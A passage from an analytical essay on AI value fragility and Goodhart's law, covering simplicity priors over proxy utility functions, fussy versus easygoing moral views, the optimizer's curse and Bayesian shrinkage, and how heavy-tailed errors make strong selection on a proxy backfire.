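The bound depends almost entirely on that supposition. Suppose instead that each cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million. An informed agent can then reach at least one outcome in a given cell in about 63 per cent of environments. With the same values of V and b, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4. Reality is presumably somewhere between these extremes. Some good outcomes depend on a single condition, such as the existence of a cure, and are out of reach in every version if that condition fails. Others, such as a town where people are well fed, can come about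 in many unrelated ways. The theorem still rules out generalization between cells, so an agent that learns that one kind of suffering is bad learns nothing about other kinds.

### Weighting simple functions more heavily

Even a finite count of concepts is useless for predicting what a system will learn unless the concepts are weighted. In *Magical Categories*, an essay about teaching an AI to recognize smiles from example photographs, Yudkowsky points out that for any realistic amount of training data, superexponentially many concepts fit all of the examples. If an image has 65,536 black or white pixels, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and a concept can label each one positive or negative. For any image outside the training data, exactly half of the concepts that fit the data label it positive. Counting these concepts equally therefore implies that learning never works, but image classifiers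 often get new images right.

The usual remedy is a *simplicity prior*, which gives more weight to functions with shorter programs. If you feed random bits to a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. Cross and colleagues suggested this kind of distribution over proxies, citing evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But they note that choosing a different universal machine can make the weight of any given function as large or as small as you like.

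Suppose that on some machine the shortest program for true utility has 1,000 bits and the shortest one for a ruinous proxy has 1,020. If other programs add little weight, true utility is about a million times as likely as that proxy. A second machine reads one bit first. If the bit is 1, it computes the ruinous proxy without reading any further, and if the bit is 0, it treats the remaining bits as the first machine would. This second machine is also universal, but it gives the ruinous proxy at least half of the weight.

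Theorists usually reply that switching machines changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, which enough data will outweigh. This reply works when the data distinguish between the candidates, but it doesn't help with the proxies that matter here, which agree on all the data and differ only in rare, extreme states.

A more ordinary machine wouldn't necessarily be reassuring either. If human values are as complex as Yudkowsky thinks, leaving something out usually makes the program shorter. An omission that saves 50 bits makes a proxy about 10¹⁵ times as likely as true utility before any data are seen. A simplicity prior therefore favours subset proxies, the kind that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found ruinous when ignored features can fall far enough. Training data would rule out such a proxy if it gave wrong answers in familiar cases, but not if it ignored something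 present in every training example, as consciousness may be in examples drawn from human life.

It is also unclear how far reasoning about Turing machines applies to neural networks. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one participant derives the prior from random bits as above, and another sees no reason to expect this kind of reasoning to transfer to neural networks. Some people would rather count settings of a network's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, than count functions. The two counts differ because many settings can produce the same behaviour. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two parameters, each between 0 and 1, so that only their product affects its output. If every product is equally likely, half of the products are below 0.5, but if every pair of parameters is equally likely, about 85 per cent are.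 Training doesn't draw parameters at random either, since it adjusts them to fit data.

### The errors that training produces

For someone about to deploy an AI system, the relevant measure is the probability that their training process produced each possible proxy, given that the proxy passed their tests. Nobody knows this distribution for human values. *Formalizing the fragility of values* states the belief that, with a plausible amount of optimization, a non-trivial fraction of the approximations that would really end up in an AI system would be catastrophic, and a non-trivial fraction would lead to good outcomes. This position is more moderate than "most" or "almost none", but the note doesn't estimate either fraction.

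Tests can change these fractions a great deal, sometimes for the worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 per cent of trained proxies have widespread but harmless errors, such as slightly wrong weights, and 1 per cent are accurate everywhere except in a narrow, ruinous spike. The developers reject any proxy with more than a tiny average error. This eliminates 99.9 per cent of the harmless proxies, because their errors show up in nearly every sample. If the test misses a spike 37 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example with 1,000 random samples, then about 79 per cent of the proxies that pass are ruinous, up from 1 per cent before the test.

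Different tests would catch different errors. Checking the states that each proxy rates highest would catch many spikes, if people could recognize a bad state when they saw one. So estimating how many errors are ruinous requires knowing how developers choose which systems to deploy, as well as what training produces.

Carlsmith's comparison between people uses value differences that already exist. He asks what would stop classical utilitarians from splitting, after long reflection, into many factions with slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure, each of which sees little value in the others' ideal universe. If that seems unlikely, the reason might also help us identify which errors in an AI's values are tolerable. He notes that such comparisons can provide clues about different sorts of AI. But people share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing, so the differences between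 them come from a different distribution than a trained network's errors, and are probably less often ruinous.

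## How much depends on the shape of human values?

The same error can be ruinous under one true utility function and minor under another. Suppose the quality of a future depends on five features, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored from 0 to 1. An agent brings about a future that scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. That future is worth 0 if true utility is the product of the five scores, and 0.8 if it is their average.

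Small shortfalls in every feature also lower the product more than the average. If five features each score 0.95, the product is 0.77 and the average is 0.95. With a hundred features, the product is below 0.01 and the average is still 0.95. Yudkowsky in effect treats true utility as a product of those features when he concludes that losing consciousness or boredom alone would leave a future without value.

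### Multiplying or averaging

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, asks what fraction of the futures open to humanity, if it survives, would achieve most of the value they could. It weights the futures by how likely they would be if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best ones. The essay uses the product as a toy model, giving each feature an independent random score, uniform between 0 and 1. Each score averages one half, so the product of five averages 1/32, or about 0.03.

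Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and compare other futures with a *best feasible future*, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *near-best* future has more than 90 per cent of that value, and a *mostly-great* future has more than 50 per cent. The table applies these definitions to the five random scores.

| | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value, out of 1 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
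| Futures worth more than 0.5 | 0.08% | 50% |
| Mostly-great futures | 0.6% | 62% |
| Near-best futures | 0.03% | 0.4% |

They call a moral view *fussy* if mostly-great futures are very unlikely under it, say less than 1 per cent likely, and *easygoing* if a wide range of futures comes close to the best. The product is fussy by this standard and the average is not, although near-best futures are rare under both.

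The result depends heavily on the assumption that the five scores are independent. A civilization that gets one feature right may tend to get the others right too. If all five scores were always equal, the product would exceed 0.5 in about 13 per cent of futures instead of 0.08 per cent.

The scale of utility matters just as much. The fifth root of the product ranks all futures exactly as the product does, and so does the sum of logarithms from the budget example. But the fifth root has a mean of 0.40 and exceeds 0.5 in 27 per cent of futures. We can only determine which scale is right from attitudes to gambles. A future that scores 0.5 on every feature has a value of 0.03 under the product, so anyone whose true utility is the product would prefer a gamble with a 4 per cent chance of a perfect future and a 96 per cent chance of extinction. Under the fifth root, the same future has a value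 of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected value of only 0.04.

Many people would reject the gamble, and their true utility is then less fussy than the product. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their conclusion isn't intuitive. It implies that we should hope for a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction over the certainty of many futures that seem truly wonderful. (They add that hoping for a gamble doesn't commit anyone to choosing it, since it may be wrong to take such risks on behalf of others.)

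A fussy view is also not necessarily fragile. The toy model draws futures at random, whereas value fragility concerns an agent that aims very hard at almost the right thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point in their next essay: very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet engineers routinely build them. Suppose true utility is the total happiness in the universe. This view is fussy because nearly all uses of matter produce little happiness. But an agent that filled the universe with minds 5 per cent less happy than the happiest possible ones would still achieve 95 per cent of the value.

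### Does value have an upper limit?

An easygoing person might be content with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call *common-sense utopia*, a future in which a hundred billion people at any time live wonderfully happy and free lives in our solar system, with very little suffering among animals or digital beings. Their essay examines which moral views would count this future as mostly-great.

If value grows in proportion to resources, without limit, an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, since by the essay's count our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies. Settling all the galaxies wouldn't be enough to get close to the best feasible value either if the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that they are, partly because wealth, city sizes and many other quantities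 are distributed that way. They also cite a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about the possible uses of a galaxy because it covers only human experiences.

Whether an upper limit on value helps depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the entire universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve that levels off is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice value is again proportional to resources.

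The limit might instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose that x solar systems' worth of flourishing has a value of 1 − 2⁻ˣ, so that common-sense utopia gets halfway to the limit. A civilization now fills all 10²² stars within reach, but two solar systems' worth of its resources produce suffering that is as bad as the flourishing is good. There are two ways to add this up:

- *Separately*: the good parts are worth almost exactly 1 and the bad parts −0.75, for a total of 0.25.
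- *Jointly*: we subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the curve, which gives a total of almost exactly 1.

Separate aggregation is therefore fussy about suffering, even if it is easygoing about everything else. Joint aggregation is easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. Under this view, if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled out the good elsewhere, adding one utopian solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. Views that limit the value of the difference humanity makes can favour an option even when the alternative gives the universe as a whole an equal or better chance of reaching every level of value. And if there is no limit to how bad suffering can be, a small chance of a terrible future can make extinction look preferable.

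These are serious objections. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that easygoing views are only a small share of the possible ones, but this again counts views without weighting them by how probable they are. A single view can deserve a lot of credence however many rivals philosophers can construct, and the widespread sense that common-sense utopia would be nearly as good as possible is some evidence for an easygoing view.

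### Values that tolerate errors

Carlsmith doesn't think value fragility holds for all value systems, and he mentions several kinds of exceptions.

Some values are *satiable*, meaning that a small amount of resources nearly satisfies them. Suppose an AI devotes one millionth of those 10²² stars to human flourishing and the rest to something worthless. If value is proportional to resources, people get one millionth of the value of the best future. If value is 1 − 2⁻ˣ, where x is the amount of resources, their 10¹⁶ solar systems give them almost all of it. If human values are satiable, fragility is therefore false for every error that leaves people a small share of the resources, as many tradeoff proxies do. Fragility can still hold for errors that leave them no share, because even satiable values need some resources.

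An AI's satiable goals offer less protection. Carlsmith observes that the most resource-hungry part of an AI's values may eventually dominate how it uses resources. An AI that gets 99 per cent of its possible utility from one planet might still want the galaxies for the last 1 per cent.

Another exception is an agent that cares somewhat about how things go by other people's standards. Suppose 99 per cent of an agent's utility is the share of resources it spends on its own project, and 1 per cent is human satisfaction. If human satisfaction is s/(s + 0.000001), where s is people's share of the resources, the agent does best by giving them about one ten-thousandth of the resources, which leaves them 99 per cent satisfied. But if human satisfaction is simply s, the agent gives people nothing, because each unit of resources is worth 99 times as much to it in its own project.

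Concern for others thus makes fragility false in this example only because human values are satiable. If people want as much as possible, a more generous agent might still give them only a fixed share, such as 10 per cent, which would reduce their loss but leave them without the other 90 per cent. Carlsmith adds that the agent has to know what people want and pursue it without mixing in its own preferences. An error in values could also remove or distort concern for others, so the exception covers only errors that leave it mostly intact.

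The last exception is views that are mainly about avoiding suffering. On such a view, a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks is fine. Carlsmith's argument for fragility implies that an optimized future will be worth about as much as a random arrangement of matter, but here a random arrangement is close to the best possible outcome. In the four-state world, Empty would have no regret, so Proxy 2 would be harmless.

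If most errors lead to lifeless futures, this makes the "most" form of fragility false. The "some" form remains true, because an AI that valued something closely tied to suffering could still produce the worst outcome. The exception also applies only if suffering is nearly all that matters. In *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) tentatively estimates that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. With those weights, an empty universe would be better than one full of suffering, which limits how bad the typical failure is. But fragility would still be true, because an empty universe would have none of the happiness it could have contained.

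### The part that keeps growing

Defenders of fragility have a good reply to anyone who relies on satiable values. Most people seem to have mixed values, and even if one part levels off, another may keep growing with resources and end up deciding how good the future is. For example, suppose that x solar systems' worth of flourishing is worth

(1 − 2⁻ˣ) + x/1,000,000

The growing part adds only a millionth per solar system, so it barely affects any choice we face today. But filling 10²² solar systems is worth about 10¹⁶, nearly all of it from the growing part. Common-sense utopia is worth about 0.5, a negligible fraction of that.

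Suppose instead that the growing part accounts for 1 per cent of the value of the best future. True utility is then 0.99 × (1 − 2⁻ˣ) + 0.01 × x/10²². Common-sense utopia is worth about 0.5 out of 1, and ten such solar systems are worth 0.99. The growing part appears to have a small weight in both formulas, but the previous formula sets that weight per solar system, while this one sets it as a share of the total.

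Moorhouse and MacAskill face the same choice when they ask how to act under moral uncertainty. The simplest method sets extinction to 0 and the best feasible future to 1 on every view, then averages the results. In their example, an unbounded view values common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and two bounded views value it at 0.8. With equal credence in all three, the average is 0.53, which counts as mostly-great.

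They reject this method because it makes a view's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using the method would then have cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been, even in decisions about benefits whose size hadn't changed. The two methods they find more plausible give unbounded views more influence over choices between futures that are better than extinction. One scales the views so that value varies across outcomes by the same amount on each view, and the other compares the views in pairs, starting from judgements both views share.

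One drawback of this reply is that, if value is proportional to resources, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention a counterargument to giving unbounded views so much influence. If we imagine dividing influence among moral views before learning what the world is like, an unbounded view would recommend placing most of its influence in worlds that allow far more value than ours, which would leave it little in this one. They say that comparisons between moral theories are too difficult to support strong conclusions.

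Even if the growing part dominates, fragility is much less worrying for errors that spare the satiable part. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value as barren or hollow. Such a future might be our own world without its harm and pain. An AI that gave people common-sense utopia but wasted all the other stars would then lose almost all attainable value, as the fragility claim predicts, yet everyone alive would still be very happy.

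## When does picking the highest estimate only disappoint?

A future can fall far short of its proxy score and still be a good one. Anyone who picks the highest of several noisy estimates should expect a shortfall, even if no estimate is biased and the extreme options are no more unusual than the rest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are *unbiased*, which means that for any given project, the errors average out to zero. But a project can have the highest estimate because it is valuable or because its error is large and positive. The chosen project's error is usually positive, so its estimate is too high on average.

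In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a company that picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. This *expected disappointment* grows with the number of options, to 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

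Disappointment is the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value, so it differs from regret. In the example, regret is zero because all the options are equally good. The table covers the case where the three true values are evenly spaced instead. The disappointments and probabilities come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, and the regret follows from them.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
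|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The paper originally gave a disappointment of 0.22 for a gap of 1. That figure seems to be the top estimate minus the true value of the *best* option, which understates the disappointment whenever the company picks another option.

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, who reprints the examples in his *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019), gives a short proof that expected disappointment is never negative. Let Vᵢ be the estimate for option i and μᵢ its true value. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the one with the highest true value. Then

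Vₐ − μₐ ≥ Vₐ − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because b is at least as good as a, and the second because a has the highest estimate. The true values alone determine which option is b, so b's estimate is unbiased and the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more.

The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent, but the size of the effect depends on how they are related. Two plans for the same oil field, for example, may share an estimate of how much oil it holds. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, so a company that picks the higher estimate overestimates its choice on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the average disappointment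 is zero.

### A thousand options

Selection can't help when all the options are equally good. Suppose instead that the true values of 1,000 options follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors follow the same curve independently of the true values. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 3.24, so the top estimate averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.58. Since true values and errors are equally spread out, each contributes half of that on average, so the chosen option's true value averages about 2.29.

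That is half the estimate, but an option picked at random would be worth 0 on average. The best of the 1,000 options averages 3.24, so the regret is about 0.95. Adding more options increases the disappointment and the regret, but also the true value of the chosen option.

| Number of options | Top estimate | Its true value | Best true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
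| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

In every row, the chosen option has about 71 per cent of the best true value. This percentage is the correlation between estimates and true values, and in this model it doesn't change with the number of options.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what we knew about the option's value before we estimated it. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the error has standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value μ, given the estimate V, is proportional to

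exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ² − (V − μ)²/2σ²)

The most probable μ is the one that makes the sum of the two squared terms smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ², and the solution is

μ = m + α(V − m), where α = 1/(1 + σ²/τ²)

The density is again a bell curve, so its peak is also its average. The corrected estimate therefore moves from V toward the prior mean, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. If the errors are small compared with the spread of true values, α is close to 1 and the estimate barely moves. With 1,000 options, σ = τ = 1 and m = 0, α is one half and the top estimate of 4.58 shrinks to 2.29, which is correct on average.

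Picking the highest corrected estimate doesn't bring the curse back. Each corrected estimate is the option's average true value across all cases with the same original estimates. The choice depends only on those estimates, so it gives no further information about the errors.

If every option has the same prior and the same error size, shrinkage changes how good we expect the chosen option to be but not which option we choose. Halving 1,000 estimates leaves them in the same order, so the regret is still 0.95, and only better estimates can reduce it. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a similar point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) about a plan that involves a separate choice in each of several situations. Making the apparently best choice each time isn't a mistake, but someone who averages the winning estimates will overrate the plan.

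### When the correction changes the choice

Shrinking the estimates can change the choice when some are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulates a charity evaluator that ranks charities by lives saved. True effects have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The errors have a standard deviation of 50 for "grounded" charities and 200 for "speculative" ones, so α is 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. An estimate of 300 for a speculative charity then shrinks to 60, while an estimate of 100 for a grounded one shrinks to 80, so the grounded charity ranks higher.

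With 15 charities of each type, the highest raw estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93 per cent of the time, but the top grounded charity was usually better. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as trusting the raw ranking. This is because the top speculative estimate is about 388 on average and the top grounded one about 194, but the formula shrinks them to about 78 and 155. When titotal corrected the estimates, the evaluator picked a grounded charity 90 per cent of the time and did better than under any of the uncorrected rules.

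Adding unreliable options can therefore make a naive chooser worse off, though still much better off than picking at random. This depends on the spread of the errors relative to the spread of the true effects, not on uncertainty alone. titotal notes that if one type of charity has errors twice as large but true effects that are also twice as spread out, both types get the same weight.

### Regressional Goodhart is not extremal Goodhart

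The 1,000 options are an example of regressional Goodhart, with the estimate as the proxy and the true value as the true utility. Manheim and Garrabrant model the metric as the goal plus bell-shaped noise, and point out that selecting for a high metric still raises the goal on average. They call this the simplest Goodhart effect and say that it occurs with any inexact metric. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether regressional Goodhart belongs under Goodhart's law, since it seems only to describe the error that any imperfect proxy must have. The post favors reserving the law for failures beyond that error.

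The separate name is still useful because regressional Goodhart does not support the claim that most optimal states are bad. If the true utilities and errors of states are distributed like those of the 1,000 options, a state with a proxy score of 1 has a 24 per cent chance of being worse than average, while a state with a score of 4.58 has a chance of about 0.06 per cent. Raising the threshold for the near-optimal set therefore reduces the share of bad states in it. For extremal Goodhart to occur, something must make the relationship between proxy and true utility worse at high scores.

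A very noisy proxy can still miss most of the attainable value. If the errors are ten times as spread out as the true values, the correlation between the proxy and the true values is about 0.1, and the state with the highest score has only about 10 per cent of the best true utility (measured from the average). That state is still better than average, and a proxy this noisy is much more than "slightly wrong". If errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, stronger selection may stop helping.

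### What the correction needs

Shrinkage works perfectly in these models because we know both the prior and the distribution of errors. In practice people see only the estimates, whose variance is the sum of the variances of the true values and the errors. In the example with 1,000 options, that sum is 2. True values could account for 1, 1.9 or 0.1 of it, with errors making up the rest, and each split would fit the estimates equally well. The top estimate of 4.58 should then shrink to 2.29, 4.35 or 0.23, respectively. Choosing between these answers requires outside evidence about how accurate the estimates are.

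Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, called the Bayesian solution, which shrinks estimates toward a prior, "straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell disagrees in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He argues that shrinkage may be excellent for an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of how those projects turned out, but that most philanthropic decisions have no such record. He adds that treating every outcome as equally likely doesn't solve this, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". He also objects that adjusting by intuition, as GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky suggests, may be sensible but isn't a Bayesian calculation.

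A critic in the discussion *[Link] The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) replied that we can always specify a prior, and that the curse affects the ranking only when some options are better understood than others. The former analyst answered that it is often very hard to defend any particular prior, and the critic responded that it is equally hard to attack one. The critic also argued that abandoning probabilities doesn't remove the curse, because someone who picks the project that looks good under the most models will tend to overestimate how many models it is actually good under.

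A prior is always available, but using one is guaranteed to prevent disappointment on average only if the prior and the error model are accurate. Someone who assumes a prior standard deviation of 3 when the real one is 1 would shrink the top estimate of 4.58 only to about 4.1, and would be nearly as disappointed as without any correction. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to make results less sensitive to the choice of prior. This may limit the harm from a poor prior, but it can't make up for missing evidence.

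Even with data on past errors, a correction can be too large. Titotal points out that errors for similar projects are often correlated, so a correction that assumes independence shrinks the estimates too much. Earlier scrutiny may also have already removed some of the bias. GiveWell, for example, multiplies the effect that studies found for deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. Applying the full correction as well would partly count the same doubt twice. Titotal concludes that a correction is worth having, but that a badly chosen one could make the estimates worse.

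The prior is harder to set when the options are possible futures, because nobody has a record of how highly optimized futures turned out. An error model based on ordinary cases may also fail for the options that score highest. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 options are unfamiliar and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. One of these ten then gets the top estimate about 98 per cent of the time, and the top estimate averages about 15.5. Someone who still halves every estimate expects the choice to be worth nearly 8, but on average it is worth only about 0.2. If they knew which ten estimates were unreliable, they could shrink those by 99 per cent instead and almost always choose one of the other 990, with an average true value of about 2.3.

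## Are most of the states that score highest on a proxy bad?

With bell-shaped errors, stricter selection leaves fewer bad states at the top. Extremal Goodhart is the contrary claim that most top-scoring states are bad. But a proxy often has a single highest-scoring state, so "most" has to refer to a larger set. That set could be the states that score near the maximum, all the states that tie for the highest score, or the possible outcomes of a search that involves chance, such as best-of-N.

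Manheim and Garrabrant in effect use the first of these, since their regulator permits every state whose proxy score reaches a threshold. The answer can reverse depending on how far the threshold lies below the maximum. The earlier proxy equals true utility, 1 − x, except for a narrow spike that reaches 1.01 at x = 1. With a margin of 0.005, the near-optimal set lies entirely inside the spike, so every state in it is nearly worthless. With a margin of 0.02, the set also includes every state up to x = 0.01. These excellent states cover about 500 times the length of the qualifying part of the spike, so only 0.2 per cent of the set is bad. A perfect maximizer still ends up in the spike, but an agent that picks uniformly at random from the states within 0.02 of the maximum almost never does.

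### Rare errors can outnumber rarer successes

Suppose many states tie for the top score. A share e of all states is bad and gets the top score by mistake, and a share g deserves it. (Here e is a share of states, not the largest gap between proxy and true utility.) The bad share of the top is then

e/(e + g)

The table applies this to a million states, 1,000 of which are bad but get the top score. In every row, the proxy scores the other 99.9 per cent of states correctly.

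| Excellent states | Bad share of the top |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1% |

The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases. If one person in 100,000 has a disease and the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, about 99 per cent of the people it flags are healthy.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the top-scoring states, because it mostly reflects the huge number of mediocre states that the proxy correctly scores low. The share of top-scoring states that are bad depends on how many bad states get a top score compared with the number of excellent ones. When only ten states are excellent, a single bad state with a top score makes up 9 per cent of the top. Errors that confuse one mediocre state with another matter less. If only ten of the 1,000 errors give a bad state the top score and the rest are between mediocre states, the bad share in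 the first row falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

### The weights can reverse the count

The table counts every state equally. Suppose instead that the states are a language model's possible responses, weighted by their probability under the base distribution. If each of the ten excellent responses has a probability of one in 10,000 and each of the 1,000 errors one in a billion, then g is 0.001 and e is 0.000001. The bad share of the top drops from 99 per cent to 0.1 per cent, although neither the proxy nor true utility has changed.

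Volume is the obvious measure for continuous states, but it depends on how we describe them. Suppose a state consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the top-scoring states are either excellent, with all ten numbers below 0.2, or wrongly rated, with all ten above 0.9. The wrongly rated region is half as wide in each of the ten directions, so it makes up only one part in 1,025 of the top-scoring volume. If we instead describe the same states by the squares of those numbers, the excellent states have all ten squares below 0.04, and the wrongly rated ones have all ten above 0.81. The wrongly rated region is now 4.75 times as wide in each direction, so it makes up all but one part in 5.8 million of the top-scoring volume.

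Neither description is more correct than the other. If some process will pick the state, it is natural to weight each state by how likely the process is to try it. For best-of-N, these weights are the base distribution. For a perfect maximizer with a single best state, no weights are needed, and the only question is whether that state is bad.

### The tail of the error

Most proxies don't give thousands of states exactly the same score. In a more flexible model, the proxy is true utility plus an error, and we consider only the states that score at least t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how the average true utility of these states changes as t rises. They note that this model could represent an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions.

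The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential, even e^(−0.001x). Consider two states with true utilities of 1 and 0. Either can pass the threshold with a large enough error, but the better state can pass with a slightly smaller error. The table shows how many times as likely the better state is to pass as the worse one, for three kinds of error.

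| Threshold t | Power law (chance of an error above x is 1/x³) | Exponential (chance is e⁻ˣ) | Bell curve with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.72 | 110 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 2.72 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 2.72 | about 10⁴³ |

If errors follow a bell curve, stricter selection increasingly favours the better state. If they follow a power law, which is heavy-tailed, the two states eventually become almost equally likely to pass. An error above 100 is then almost as likely as one above 99, so nearly everything that passes owes its score to a huge error.

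Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of both results for errors that are independent of true utility. If the errors have a sufficiently regular heavy tail and true utility has a much lighter one, the average true utility of the selected states returns to the average over all states as t rises. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors' tail shrinks faster than every exponential and true utility has no upper limit, the average true utility of the selected states grows without limit.

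Exponential errors are an intermediate case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang combine them with a true utility that is evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the average error is 0.1, selection raises average true utility from 0.5 to 0.9. Making the threshold stricter after that neither raises nor lowers the average.

They also prove that with the same true utility and power-law errors, proxy and true utility become negatively correlated among the states that score highest on the proxy. The next table gives an example in which the chance of an error above x is (0.01/x)^2.5 for x above 0.01. These errors are usually tiny, and over all states the proxy's correlation with true utility is 0.999.

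| States kept | Average true utility | Share with true utility below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 50% |
| Top 1 in 60 | 0.99 | 0.07% |
| Top 1 in 4,900 | 0.88 | 4% |
| Top 1 in 230,000 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Top 1 in 36 million | 0.52 | 47% |

The last column measures extremal Goodhart, with "bad" defined as a true utility below 0.5. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, the share of bad states at the top falls almost to zero, then rises towards 50 per cent, their share of all states, without ever exceeding it. With heavy-tailed errors that are independent of true utility, most of the highest-scoring states are therefore bad only if most states in the base distribution are bad. If 99.9 per cent of all states were bad, 99.9 per cent of the top would eventually be bad too. Carlsmith's argument that an extremely optimized state should be worth about as much as a random one holds exactly in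 this model, if "random" means drawn from the base distribution.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the power-law case to derive a rough limit on how selective one should be. If the correlation between proxy and true utility is ρ, keeping less than a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates can be counterproductive. The limit is about the top 48 per cent for a correlation of 0.9 and about the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the table's example, the limit is about the top 5 per cent, which is slightly less selective than the point where average true utility peaks.

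The rule doesn't hold for other distributions. With bell-shaped errors, selection never becomes counterproductive. When true utility and error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If true utility does, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1, so the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. If the error does, the correlation turns negative, but in one example this happened only around the top one in four million, far beyond the limit the rule would set.

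For log-normal errors, whose logarithms follow a bell curve, they found numerically that true utility seemed to rise, fall and then rise again, though they caution that the computation may be unreliable. Any second rise would have to be temporary, because Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility eventually returns to its average for a class of errors that includes log-normal ones.

Simulations of best-of-N selection gave similar results. Kwa and colleagues sampled up to 65,536 candidates at a time, with errors typically half as large as the differences in true utility. With bell-shaped errors, the true utility of the highest-scoring candidate kept rising with the number of candidates. In five of six combinations with log-normal or moderately heavy power-law errors, true utility began to fall after roughly 100 to 1,000 candidates. With extremely heavy-tailed errors, it never rose noticeably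 above the average.

### Losing the gains or ending up worse off

In the table, selection that is too strict loses nearly all of the earlier gain, but it still does slightly better than picking at random. If the errors are independent of true utility, the states selected above a threshold can't be worse on average than all states together, because a better state needs a smaller error to pass and so is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. For a language model, the worst possible average is therefore that of its ordinary responses, which is far less alarming than the average of Carlsmith's random arrangements of matter.

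True utility can fall below the starting point when bad states are more prone to large positive errors than good ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which true utility is at most 0 and worse states are exponentially rarer. The errors have a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true utility, so comparing these two statistics across levels would reveal nothing unusual. But the errors have slightly heavier tails in worse states. The chance of an error above x shrinks roughly like 1/x⁴ in the best states and more slowly, like 1/x^3.1, in states with a true utility of −9. So although states at −9 are about 8,000 times rarer, they outnumber the best states among scores above roughly 22,000 times the typical error. At higher thresholds, even worse states become the most common, and average true utility falls without limit.

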